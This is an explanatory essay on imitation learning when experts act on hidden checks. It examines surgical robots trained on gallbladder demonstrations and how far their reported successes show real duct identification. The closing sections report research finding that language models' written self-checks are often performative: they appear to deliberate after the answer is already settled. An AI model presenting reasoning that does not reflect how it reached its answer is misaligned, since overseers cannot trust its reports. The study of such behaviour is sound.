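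The two methods that Tagor and colleagues propose use the sequential test to exclude such readings. They reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, whereas imitators that used every observation almost always failed. Even with the right observations, behaviour cloning reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze but only 71% in a large one, because small errors accumulated. All of these methods depend on someone drawing the causal diagram correctly, which for surgery requires knowing which hidden checks exist.

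### The expert has no need to be cautious

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the expert's policy and the one an imitator learns the imitation gap. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first is worth 1 point but needs a code, which the agent would have to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two are worth minus 2, and their order changes every time. An expert who knows the order always opens the best door. An imitator that doesn't know it picks one of the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It would do better to work out the code, but the expert never demonstrates that.

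A bailout is like the first door. A robot without the X-ray may have a good reason to bail out when a surgeon who has seen a normal X-ray has none. The right policy for a learner with less information can therefore be missing from the demonstrations, even if every demonstration is correct. *RAIL*, a 2026 method for training robots, addresses this by restricting the teacher to information that the student can also obtain. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the goal as performing at least as well as the expert, which leaves room for precautions that the expert did not need.

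The expert may also not need to look. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only a short distance. It should walk to either end and turn back if the goal isn't there. The expert already knows where the goal is and heads straight for it. An imitator steps left or right at random until it comes within sight of an end.

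Dai and colleagues found something similar in models that answer questions about images. In the methods they studied, a teacher model receives an enlarged crop of the relevant detail, and a student model learns to match the teacher's answers from the full image. The detail takes up a median of 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. Students from four published methods answered yes to false claims about an image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the model they started from. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but the students used it on only 7% to 59% of questions. The teacher already had the crop, so it answered confidently without zooming.

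This overconfidence is compatible with policy averaging, even though averaging should make an uninformed student hesitant. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same average for language models and predicts that a student can become less certain when it copies a teacher with extra information. But in Dai and colleagues' analysis, only behaviour that varies with the hidden information gets averaged. The student copies unchanged anything the teacher does every time, such as answering without zooming. A surgical policy could likewise reproduce the surgeon's steady pace and lack of hesitation while averaging the decision that justified them.

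Dai and colleagues rewarded a student for zooming in on the right region. It kept 87% of the original zooming and gave fewer false confirmations than the four earlier students. The reward worked because the missing detail was in the student's own image. A robot can likewise learn to look behind the gallbladder, but zooming in on its own image won't reveal an X-ray on another screen.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

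A policy that takes its own earlier actions as input can make another mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but without this knowledge, reasonably gives each box a probability of one half. But the expert finds the prize every time in the recordings, so once the model has picked a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half.

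Suppose that in the 100 operations the surgeon clips the tube only after the hidden check has passed. In the recordings, then, a clipped tube is always safe. A policy that samples from its prediction places clips 90% of the time, whether or not the tube is safe. Its next picture shows a clipped tube, and every clipped tube in the recordings was then cut. The policy therefore cuts with probability one, even though its own clips carry no information about the patient. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes such "auto-suggestive delusions" as a risk whenever a predictor learns from agents who acted on a hidden variable.

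To avoid the error, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions. It can learn from what happens after it acts, but it must not use the action as evidence of what was true beforehand. In causal notation, P(v | do(a)) = P(v), so choosing to clip leaves the chance of a safe tube at 90%. This requires knowing that the check result influenced the surgeon's action and not the other way round, and a table of recorded actions and outcomes does not establish that direction.

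Asking the model for a good result can cause the same error. Suppose the recordings include a few injuries, and an engineer asks the model to continue an operation that ends without one. The model then predicts what surgeons did in operations that ended well, and in most of those the tube was safe to cut. This makes the model more likely to cut, even though the request doesn't change the patient's anatomy.

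A hidden check also makes cutting look safer than it is. All 90 cuts in the recordings end well, so a model trained to predict outcomes would learn that cutting this tube causes no injuries. If a robot cut in all 100 operations, it would cause 10 injuries. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on models that predict the effects of a robot's actions, explains that missing information causes this kind of bias only if it also influenced whoever chose the action. Researchers then need randomised actions, a log of the hidden information, or further assumptions about how the hidden variable works. Randomising cuts in patients would be unacceptable, so a log is the practical choice.

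### Finding out along the way

Sometimes a learner can discover the hidden fact as it works. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, 2022) studied when this lets it catch up with the expert. They compared training only on the expert's recordings with on-policy training, in which the learner acts and is corrected or scored in the situations it reaches itself.

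In the simplest test, the learner faces five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner sees only an unreliable signal after each pull. With on-policy training, the learner matched the expert's error rate after 2,000 pulls in every version where the signal carried any information. Without on-policy training, the result depended heavily on the settings. In the bad cases, the learner chose a lever at random and kept pulling it despite thousands of signals that the lever was wrong, so it succeeded in one episode out of five.

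The cause was the error that Ortega and colleagues describe. The learner treated its own first pull as the expert's, and each repetition strengthened the false evidence. Memory could therefore reduce an imitator's performance. In a simulation where a robot had to run at a hidden target speed, a behaviour-cloning policy did worse when it received the last five steps as input. The same memory did not harm the performance of an on-policy learner.

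Swamy and colleagues prove that an on-policy learner with memory can match the expert's average performance over a long enough episode under two main conditions. The learner's history must eventually reveal the hidden fact (identifiability), and the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes (recoverability). They measure recoverability by H, the most performance the expert can lose in recovering from a single mistake. In the long run, the gap between learner and expert is at most H times the learner's remaining error. For learners trained only on recordings, the corresponding upper bound adds up the errors from the whole episode, including the early ones.

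*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) shows that the best the imitator can do is follow the expert's average action given everything recorded so far. The paper also considers disturbances hidden from both the expert and the imitator. For example, an airline's pricing experts might know about a coming festival that the data omit, but not about the latest change in operating costs, which the data also omit. Simple cloning mixes the two, so it learns the effects of the cost changes as if the experts had intended them. The paper's method separates them by using only history from before the current disturbance began, but it cannot reveal what the experts knew.

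In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a learner has to remember. Suppose a surgeon looks behind the gallbladder, swings it back and cuts while the camera shows only the front. At the time of the cut, a policy that receives one frame at a time no longer has access to what the surgeon saw, even though the video contains it. In principle, the policy needs to store only one bit, which records whether the area behind the gallbladder was clear.

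Learning to keep that bit is harder. In Li and colleagues' longest task with camera images, none of eight training runs met their standard for remembering enough. Extra training on the expert's future behaviour raised this to six, and the success rate from 8% to 57%. Their theory also assumes that the history determines what the expert does, so it doesn't cover experts who act on private knowledge.

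Expert correction has other benefits, but they do not fill this gap. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) proves that a learner too simple to represent the expert's policy can still match the expert's results if it can ask the expert about situations it reaches itself. It then needs only to represent how good each action is. But the proof assumes that the learner and the expert observe the same state, so it does not cover a learner that cannot see the expert's X-ray.

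### Does an irreversible cut qualify?

A cut duct does not meet Swamy and colleagues' recoverability condition in any useful sense. If the score counts an injury only once, when it happens, the injury barely affects the average over a long enough episode, so the guarantee can hold while the patient is still injured. If the score counts the harm for as long as it lasts, H grows with the time left in the episode and the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

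Identifiability is also doubtful, because some of the evidence arrives too late. Bile may leak after the cut, but most of the surgeons in Way's series suspected nothing. Balazadeh and colleagues use expert demonstrations to form a starting estimate of the hidden facts, which the learner then refines through repeated attempts. In their example, a tutor works out a student's learning style over many lessons. They note that if the hidden fact changes at random every time, no learner can do well without access to it. A surgeon gets only one attempt at each gallbladder, and the learner cannot use what it discovers in one patient to identify the duct in the next.

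The steps before the cut are more promising. A robot can move tissue aside, look from the back and wait, usually without lasting harm, and each step may reveal more of the anatomy. If it waited for conclusive evidence before cutting, it would not need to recover from a wrong cut. But an expert who already knows whether to cut would not show it how long to wait. On-policy correction does not automatically solve this. An expert who can see the X-ray will say "cut" in 90 of the 100 lookalike operations and "stop" in 10, and the learner will average these corrections as it averaged the demonstrations.

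Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. They name surgical robots among the machines that should not learn by trying everything. If one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting disaster, an agent without help cannot tell which to choose. Their agent asks a mentor when it meets an unfamiliar situation. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's over time, while it asks less and less often.

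The proof assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. A hidden check violates this assumption, because the 10 unsafe operations look the same as the 90 safe ones but call for a different action. An agent that asked only about unfamiliar pictures would cut any tube that looked familiar. If it asked before every cut, it would never become self-sufficient, and the mentor would be doing the check.

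### Which checks can demonstrations restore?

A learner can recover the decision behind a missing check if the recordings contain the evidence the expert used and show what the expert does when the check fails. The table assumes plenty of recordings and a learner that fits them well.

| Missing check | What the recordings contain | Can a learner recover the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A silent judgement about visible anatomy | The evidence, with both passes and failures | Yes |
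| A spoken warning about visible anatomy, in a silent video | The evidence, with both passes and failures | Yes |
| A look earlier in the same video | The evidence, but not in the current frame | Yes, with memory |
| Resistance felt through an instrument | Tissue that sometimes visibly stretches | Partly |
| An X-ray off camera, with the ducts covered by tissue | Passes and failures that look the same | No, only how often the surgeon stops |
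| A check completed before filming | Only operations that passed | No |
| Any check, after an editor removes the failures | Only operations that passed | No |
| A check that the expert never makes | No result to act on | No |

The critical view of safety should belong in the first row, since clearing the triangle makes the evidence visible on screen. But an imitator can recover the decision only if the surgeon's next action also depends on what the dissection reveals. Suppose every bailout in Strasbourg in the year after the talk followed a failed attempt to get the view. Then surgeons went ahead in 75% of the operations where they didn't get it, so a policy that copied their most likely action would cut in all of those operations, even if it could recognise the missing view perfectly.

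## What have robots trained on gallbladder demonstrations learned?

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robot clipped and cut the cystic duct and cystic artery on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, with nobody steering it. The organs were on a bench, outside the animal. The robot had learned by imitating about 18,000 short demonstrations on more than 30 other pig gallbladders. Surgeons sometimes cut the wrong duct at this step, and the robot's success doesn't necessarily show that it learned the check they use to prevent that mistake.

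SRT-H has two neural networks. A planner chooses what to do next and expresses it in words, and a motion policy turns the words into movements of the robot's arms. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, describes how they work together. Every three seconds, the planner takes in the five latest images from the main camera. It outputs the next task (for example, placing the second clip on the left tube), a flag for whether the robot needs correcting, and a corrective instruction such as moving the right arm to the right. The motion policy receives the correction if the flag is on and the task otherwise. It also receives close-up images from cameras on the instruments, and it produces about two seconds of movement at a time. Whenever the robot needed a new clip or a different tool, it paused and a person supplied it.

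The team also recorded recoveries to prepare the robot for its own small errors. An operator deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place, then showed how to get back on course and finish the task. Axel Krieger, a Johns Hopkins University roboticist on the team, described trying to predict the robot's mistakes and adding them to the data by hand in a radio interview, Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). The team also fine-tuned the planner on corrections made while the robot was running, a form of on-policy training.

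### Who found the ducts?

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 13,188 standard demonstrations and about 5,155 recoveries, recorded on 34 pig organs and lasting about 20 hours in all. Before recording began, someone dissected each organ until it showed the critical view of safety. The paper does not say who did this, but the robot had no part in it.

The team also excluded about 10% of the organs because their anatomy was abnormal. In some, the cystic artery crossed the duct, and in others it branched. Every organ they kept had two tubes that an operator could easily separate.

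The classic error of cutting the common bile duct by mistake may not have been possible, because that duct was probably missing. The organs came from a commercial supplier, and the team clamped the end of the cystic duct to stop bile leaking from its opening. A cystic duct with an open end is no longer joined to an intact common bile duct.

A robot arm then held the gallbladder almost upright, as it would be in a human operation, and a line in the operator's headset marked where the tubes should be. The operator grasped the gallbladder, put three clips on the left tube and cut it, then did the same to the right tube. Counting a return to the starting position after each clip and cut, this makes 17 tasks. Hansen and colleagues describe the left tube as "typically the cystic duct" and the right one as typically the artery, but an operator could follow the left-to-right order without knowing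 which was which.

Two research assistants without clinical jobs, trained by a surgical resident, recorded the dataset, and one of them recorded 94% of the demonstrations. News reports gave a different impression. According to OR Manager's *Robot performs autonomous cholecystectomy using video training, voice feedback* (2025), the robot learned from videos of surgeons, and Krieger told Science Friday that the technique was to watch expert surgeons. The robot copied the assistants' clipping well, but they never had to identify the duct, so it could not have learned a surgeon's way of identifying it from them.

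To reuse each organ, the operators also used clips that did not lock and placed the scissors around the tube without closing them, except in the last repetition. The researchers later edited the recorded jaw angle to show the scissors closing. The original recordings therefore contained many moments when a person reached the tube and held back, but only to save the tissue, and the editing turned those moments into cuts.

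### A clip applier around both tubes

The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), has a video of the robot making a mistake that looks much closer to misidentification. The clip applier approaches both tubes at once. The planner then issues a correction, and the arm moves so that the applier takes in only one. Clipping both together would have been a serious error, and the robot avoided it without human intervention.

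The robot's planner had learned to check the position of the instruments and, depending on the result, either continue the task or make a correction first. Imitation worked here because the data contained both outcomes. In the standard demonstrations, the instrument was well placed and the operator carried on. In the recoveries, it was badly placed and the operator corrected it. Videos of a time-out that always ends in clipping contain no examples of a check that changes what the operator does next.

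According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner chose the correct next task 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time. It picked the right correction, out of 18 possible movements, 70% of the time. That was evidently good enough for steering, because the planner chooses again three seconds later, but the robot can't undo cutting a duct.

However, the check concerns the robot's aim, not the identity of the tube. A clip applier around two tubes is in the wrong place whichever of them is the duct, and a viewer could see the problem without knowing any anatomy. The recovery demonstrations varied the instrument's starting position but not its intended target. None of them showed an operator reaching the left tube accurately, realising that it was the wrong structure and leaving it alone. The planner could not output such a decision either, because the 17 tasks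 and 18 corrective movements it could choose from did not include dissecting further or calling a surgeon.

Suppose a patient's common bile duct lay where the robot was trained to find the left tube. If the clip applier overshot, the planner would steer it back to that duct. Better recovery from motion errors would then make the robot more likely to clip the wrong structure.

### Learning the cut from video

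In *SurgVIL*, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the cut on its own. They first trained policies on 700 demonstrations with a phantom (an artificial gallbladder), in which the robot had logged its exact movements. They then trained the same kinds of policy on the phantom data plus 700 videos, estimating the movements in the videos by fitting a model of the scissors to each frame. Their software steadied the estimates by penalising abrupt changes between frames, and it also corrected a systematic error in depth. Because the estimates were still rough, they counted errors on the video data half as much in training as errors on the phantom data.

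The team compared three types of policy. ACT (Action Chunking Transformer) is a standard imitation learner that predicts a series of movements at once and has no earlier training on other robots. π0 is a general-purpose robot model that was trained on many kinds of data before being adapted to surgery. GR00T-H is also a large pretrained model, but it was trained further on Open-H-Embodiment (2026), a large medical robotics dataset. Each policy had 20 trials in each condition.

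| Policy | Training data | Phantom | Normal pig tissue | Abnormal pig tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Phantom only | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| ACT | Phantom and video | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| π0 | Phantom only | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| π0 | Phantom and video | 65% | 35% | 20% |
| GR00T-H | Phantom only | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| GR00T-H | Phantom and video | 70% | 55% | 50% |

On average, adding video raised the success rate by 41.7 percentage points on normal tissue and 23.3 points on abnormal tissue. Twenty trials are too few to rank the policies reliably. ACT's 14 successes on normal tissue are compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%, a range that easily includes GR00T-H's rate. The benefit of video is much clearer, because it appeared for all three policies on both kinds of tissue.

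The estimated movements seem to have produced most of the improvement. In a separate task, picking up a needle, the team kept the videos but set all the estimated movements to zero. Success on tissue then rose by only 2.5 points over training on the phantom alone, compared with 16.7 points when the policies had the estimates.

The gallbladder videos, though, were the same laboratory's *ImitateCholec* demonstrations with the movement data removed. They show a research assistant using the same type of robot on pig organs that someone had already dissected. Estimating the movements from the picture is a sound way to test the method, but it does not show that a policy can learn this cut from videos of surgeons operating on patients, where the anatomy is less tidy and the decisions affect a patient.

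The trials on abnormal tissue come closer to testing whether a policy can tell the duct from the artery. In some, the two had swapped places, so a policy that always cut the left tube would have cut the wrong one. In others, the dissection was incomplete. But in every trial, three clips already in place marked the correct tube, so a policy could find it by looking for the clips alone.

The scoring also penalised caution. A trial succeeded if the robot cut the target without hurting other tissue, and failed if the robot had not finished within 40 seconds. A policy that waited because the triangle was not fully dissected, as a surgeon should, would have run out of time and failed. This did no harm in an experiment where someone had already marked the right tube, but an engineer who used this score to choose policies would favour those that cut without the view.

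Chen and colleagues report that policies trained only on the phantom frequently misjudged the target's position or depth, and sometimes approached the wrong tubular structure in the cutting task. This became less common with video, but they don't say how often it happened. In the best policy's six failures on normal tissue, the scissors may have stopped short every time, or they may sometimes have headed for the wrong tube. In a patient, stopping short wastes time, but heading for the wrong tube may cause an injury. Because clips marked the target, the most likely explanation is poor aim rather than misidentified anatomy, but a success rate can't distinguish the two.

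### When the cystic duct is "the left tube"

The same difficulty affects written criteria for success. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that takes a picture of the operation and a series of robot movements and generates a video of what would follow. The team wanted to know whether engineers could test surgical policies in it before trying them on a real robot. People had to judge the generated videos, so the team wrote down what counted as success.

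For the first clip, the robot must move its right arm to the "left tube (cystic duct)", close the applier around it, leave the clip in place and withdraw. For the cut, it must put the scissors between the second and third clips, pull the duct a few millimetres aside and close the blades. The criteria identify the cystic duct only by its position. This is nearly always accurate for organs prepared like those in *ImitateCholec*, but if the duct and artery had swapped places, a reviewer who followed the criteria would pass a robot that clipped the artery first.

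The team tested a version of SRT-H without the close-up cameras on nine single tasks. On the real robot, it placed the first clip in three of three trials, placed the third clip in two of three, and cut the duct in two of three. In the simulator, it succeeded in eight of nine. In the one simulated failure, the model-generated videos showed the scissors missing the duct or cutting the wrong tube. These videos are not evidence of how often the real robot would do the same.

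The simulator is also unreliable for detecting serious errors. In suturing tasks on a practice pad, Zbinden and colleagues found that a version trained only on successful attempts overestimated the policies' success rates by 32.5 percentage points on average. Adding failed attempts to the training data reduced the overestimate to 14 points. The gallbladder data contain successes and recoveries but no failures, so they gave the simulator no example of a cut through the wrong tube.

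### Live animals and a surgeon at the keyboard

In work on live animals, surgeons have been more closely involved in decisions. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, recorded surgeons removing the appendix from rabbits using ordinary hand-held instruments with motion sensors clipped to them. The team trained a policy on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits and tested it on four others. It completed the operation in three of them, including the final cut with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one robotic arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

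The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control to the policy and indicated by keypress which phase the operation was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. The team had intended software to identify the phase from the video. On the live animals, the software's estimate matched the surgeon's choice in only 24.6% of control steps. In an earlier test on a rabbit cadaver, the estimate had typically reached the last phase, cutting, in under 11 seconds. The software could not correct itself, because the team had designed it to move only forwards through the phases.

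The keypress supplied information that a recording lacks, because a surgeon who was not satisfied with what the instruments were holding could choose not to advance to the cut. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy, and they name the manual phase selection as a limitation.

The policy could also heat the instrument only if five conditions were met: its heat signal was strong enough, the signal occurred twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator control permitted heating. These checks help protect against a stray signal, but only the operator could judge whether the jaws held the right tissue.

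Two engineering results from the project closely fit the theory of hidden information. The team withheld the current jaw opening from the policy, because a policy that received it learned to keep closing the jaws once they had started to close. This resembles the error that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own action as evidence that the action was right. The team also used a physics simulator to compare designs that let more or less of the vision network adapt to the demonstrations. As more of it adapted, the policy matched the surgeons' recorded movements more closely, with prediction error falling from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of trials with dangerous strain at the point where an instrument enters the body rose from 6% to 69%.

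General training on surgical data did not make up for missing examples of the particular task. GR00T-H, which was trained on Open-H-Embodiment, never closed its jaws on tissue in the rabbit simulator in any of the 24 versions the team tried. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, when trained only on the phantom, it cut the right tube on normal pig tissue in 20% of trials, barely more than ACT's 15%. It had a clear lead in picking up needles, a movement common to many operations. A larger dataset of this kind may well improve such shared movements, but it would not teach identification checks unless the recordings included people making them and acting on the result.

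### Does the robot understand the operation?

OR Manager reports that when Johns Hopkins announced the SRT-H results, Krieger described them as a move towards "robots that truly understand surgical procedures", as opposed to robots that can only execute particular tasks.

SRT-H showed a fair amount of understanding of the procedure, if understanding means identifying which step comes next and whether the last one worked. The robot completed 17 tasks in order on organs of different shapes, handled changed starting positions, and kept working when the researchers used red dye to imitate blood. It also detected when a grasp had missed and tried again. An earlier robot from the same group needed markers on the tissue and a fixed plan.

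But a surgeon who understands this procedure knows why to dissect the triangle first and what finding a third tube there would mean. We would also expect eight successes from a robot that had learned to find two exposed tubes, treat the left one and then the right one in a fixed order, and correct its aim. The robot can certainly find a tube that someone has already exposed, but that is a different problem from deciding what the tube is. Reports of the work blur the two. OR Manager lists the identification of ducts and arteries among the robot's achievements, and Krieger also speaks of identifying where the artery is.

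The narrower reading is more convincing because the demonstrations contained no decisions about identity for the robot to learn. The paper is also more restrained than the announcement. Kim and colleagues claim "step-level autonomy", meaning the robot can do one part of the operation by itself. The evidence supports that claim for organs prepared this way.

A few more trials could test the broader claim. The researchers could swap the duct and artery without marking either, leave tissue over the triangle, or include an organ with a third tube. If the robot stopped in the cases where stopping was the right response, and continued on normal organs, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than aim and sequence. The published trials counted only completed tasks as successes, so they could not have revealed this ability even if the robot had it.

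Krieger also told Science Friday that a surgeon would always supervise the robot and could take over at any time. The surgeon could reasonably identify the duct and leave the clipping to the robot, but would need to check the duct properly before clipping began. Watching the robot's screen for errors offers less protection, because a surgeon who makes the same visual mistake as the robot would think it was clipping the cystic duct.

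### How many successes would be enough?

Eight successes in eight operations are consistent with a high failure rate. If the robot fails with probability p in each operation, and the operations are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − p)⁸, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.31. The true failure rate could therefore be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 63% for the rabbit policy, which succeeded in all three animals where it took control.

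Counting tasks instead of operations doesn't lower the upper limit on the risk of failure per operation. The eight gallbladders involved 136 successful tasks, so the upper limit is about 2.2% per task. But an operation has 17 tasks, and a 2.2% risk in each compounds to the same 31%.

These limits cover failures of every kind, many of which would be harmless. Patients care most about injuries, which are rare even with human surgeons. To rule out a rate of one injury per 1,000 operations at 95% confidence, a team would need 2,995 trials without an injury, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.05. A robot that caused only one injury per 2,000 operations would have a 22% chance of completing all those trials without an injury. Ruling out a rate of three per 1,000, roughly the rate for surgeons, would take about 1,000 trials without an injury.

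All these figures assume that the trials resemble the operations the robot will later perform. If a team tested only organs with normal anatomy, and the robot failed on all of the 10% the team had excluded, the overall failure rate would be at least 10%, however many trials went perfectly. Similarly, three thousand flawless cuts on dissected organs, where the left tube is the cystic duct, would show that the robot rarely slips, but not that it can identify the duct during an operation. Faults of skill were the primary cause of only 3% of the injuries in Way and colleagues' series.

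## If the check is shown, will a model carry it out or only copy its appearance?

Suppose an engineer films new demonstrations in which, before placing each clip, the surgeon draws the camera back, shows the gallbladder from the front and the back, and says that the anatomy is confirmed. Even if a policy trained on these recordings does all of this on a new organ, it may not be checking anything.

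A policy performs a check if its next action depends on the result. It merely copies the check if it makes the same pause, camera movement or statement but would clip the tube whatever the camera showed. Surgical teams do something similar when they complete a checklist as a formality. When the anatomy is normal, nobody could tell the two policies apart, because both would correctly clip the tube.

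### What the training penalty leaves out

As with the time-out that always ends in clipping, if every check in the demonstrations passes, a policy that carries out the check and one that only copies its appearance receive the same penalty. Training never scores what a policy would do after a failed check, so that depends on how the network generalises. It will probably predict another clip, because every check in the data led to one.

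Demonstrations with failed checks solve this in principle, but they have little influence if failures are rare. Suppose the check fails in a fraction f of operations, and the surgeon always stops when it does. A policy that uses the result can reach a penalty of zero at this decision. A policy that ignores it does best by clipping with probability 1 − f, for an average penalty of −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f). Using the result can therefore reduce the average penalty by at most this amount, which is 0.33 if one check in 10 fails, 0.06 if one in 100 fails, and 0.02 if three in 1,000 fail. Training also scores thousands of other frames per operation, so slightly better predictions of the instruments' movements may reduce the total penalty more than using the result would.

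### The brake light

An imitator can also rely on the wrong part of a demonstration. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example. A camera films the road and a car's dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts braking. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so seeing a pedestrian doesn't make it brake. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the view of the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

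The car example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in two simulated control tasks and three video games. They added the expert's previous action to what the imitator observed. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves more accurately in recordings not used for training, but played worse.

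In a driving experiment in a realistic video game, a policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far. It also needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3 for the other policy. A policy that scores better on held-out recordings can therefore drive worse.

In the new surgical demonstrations, the camera movement could play the same role as the brake light, because it comes before every clip and so reliably predicts clipping. A policy that has just drawn the camera back could treat its own movement as the signal to clip. The copied check would then be worse than no check, because it would trigger the cut it was meant to control.

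To fix this, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then tested which subset worked. In the two control tasks, they identified the correct inputs after tens of trial runs. A surgical team could run such trials on artificial organs but not on patients. Surgery also has no equivalent to covering the dashboard, because the same pictures show both the camera movement and the result of the check.

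### Copying the last action

Later researchers called a common form of this error the copycat problem. An expert's next action usually resembles the last one, so an imitator can score well by repeating its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) found that imitators' actions could be predicted from their previous actions more accurately than the experts' could. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) adds that imitators can often work out the previous action from earlier images, even if the engineer does not supply it. The error matters most when the action has to change. In an example from *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a car that keeps repeating its last action brakes late for a pedestrian or doesn't brake at all. A surgical policy moving steadily towards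 a clip must also change its action when a check fails.

More recent robot policies can have the opposite fault and make too little use of the past. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that they often lose the connection between past and future actions, and that training them to predict past actions too restored it. A retest in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) had mixed results, and some of the benefit came from a different part of the method, which kept the vision network fixed. A policy with this fault is also bad at checking, because it has to remember what it saw behind the gallbladder.

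*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports another version of causal confusion. Guo and colleagues trained a small module to correct a large robot model by imitating a human operator who took over when the large model went wrong. They prove that if the module receives the large model's planned action, training it is equivalent to cloning the operator's whole action from scratch, so they withheld the planned action. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10% to 53%, but the 10% is for the uncorrected model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the planned action. They call causal confusion a "standing hazard" because nobody has shown that a fix for one version works for another.

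### Do written self-checks change the answer?

Whether a model performs a check or only copies its appearance is easier to study in text. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, often with remarks such as "let me verify this". Researchers can count how often the answer changes after such a remark, or edit one step of the reasoning and run the model again.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 written solutions to maths problems from each of eight models. They counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged or replaced one correct version with another, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

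A check that nearly always confirms the first answer may still be real, since a surgeon who checks properly will also confirm the duct nearly every time. Repeating the same reasoning is more suspicious, because a surgeon who looks again from the same angle is just as unlikely to find a hidden duct. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that two open models mostly repeated their earlier reasoning when they verified an answer.

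Researchers have to interfere with the reasoning to get stronger evidence. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed numbers in the steps before a correct self-check and then asked the model for the answer. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, but other times ignored it and gave a wrong one.

Zhao and colleagues also scored the influence of each step in a solution. The score is the average change in the probability of the model's original answer when the step is altered in two cases, with the earlier steps intact and with those altered too. About 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, changed this probability by half a percentage point or less. For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. By adjusting the model's internal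 activity during an ignored check, the researchers could sometimes make the model use it, so at least some of these models were able to check but did not use that ability.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used nine models' internal activity to estimate when each had settled on an answer. The models often kept writing what looked like deliberation afterward. In 314 solutions with such passages, the settled answer never changed during the apparent deliberation. This is partly a result of how the researchers chose the passages, since they selected steps in which their estimate barely moved. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, which is more convincing evidence.

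Some models do carry out the check. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a small model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model tries one combination after another and labels each as working or not. They found parts of the network, called attention heads, that attend to the target number. When they switched off three of the 576 heads, the model almost always failed to recognise correct solutions and kept searching. Switching off three random heads did not have this effect. The model's next action therefore depended on a comparison with the target.

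### What happens when training examples contain checks

Lee and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts and receives a score for each. Training on written examples, which is behaviour cloning applied to text, has produced less encouraging results.

Kang and colleagues tested this with about 6,000 maths problems. For each problem, they had one solution containing a mistake that was later corrected, and another in which every reflection confirmed a correct answer. They trained two models on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% corrected mistakes. The models' chance of correcting a wrong answer at the next attempt stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, and did not rise with the share of corrections. For surgery, this suggests that recordings of failed checks may be necessary but not enough.

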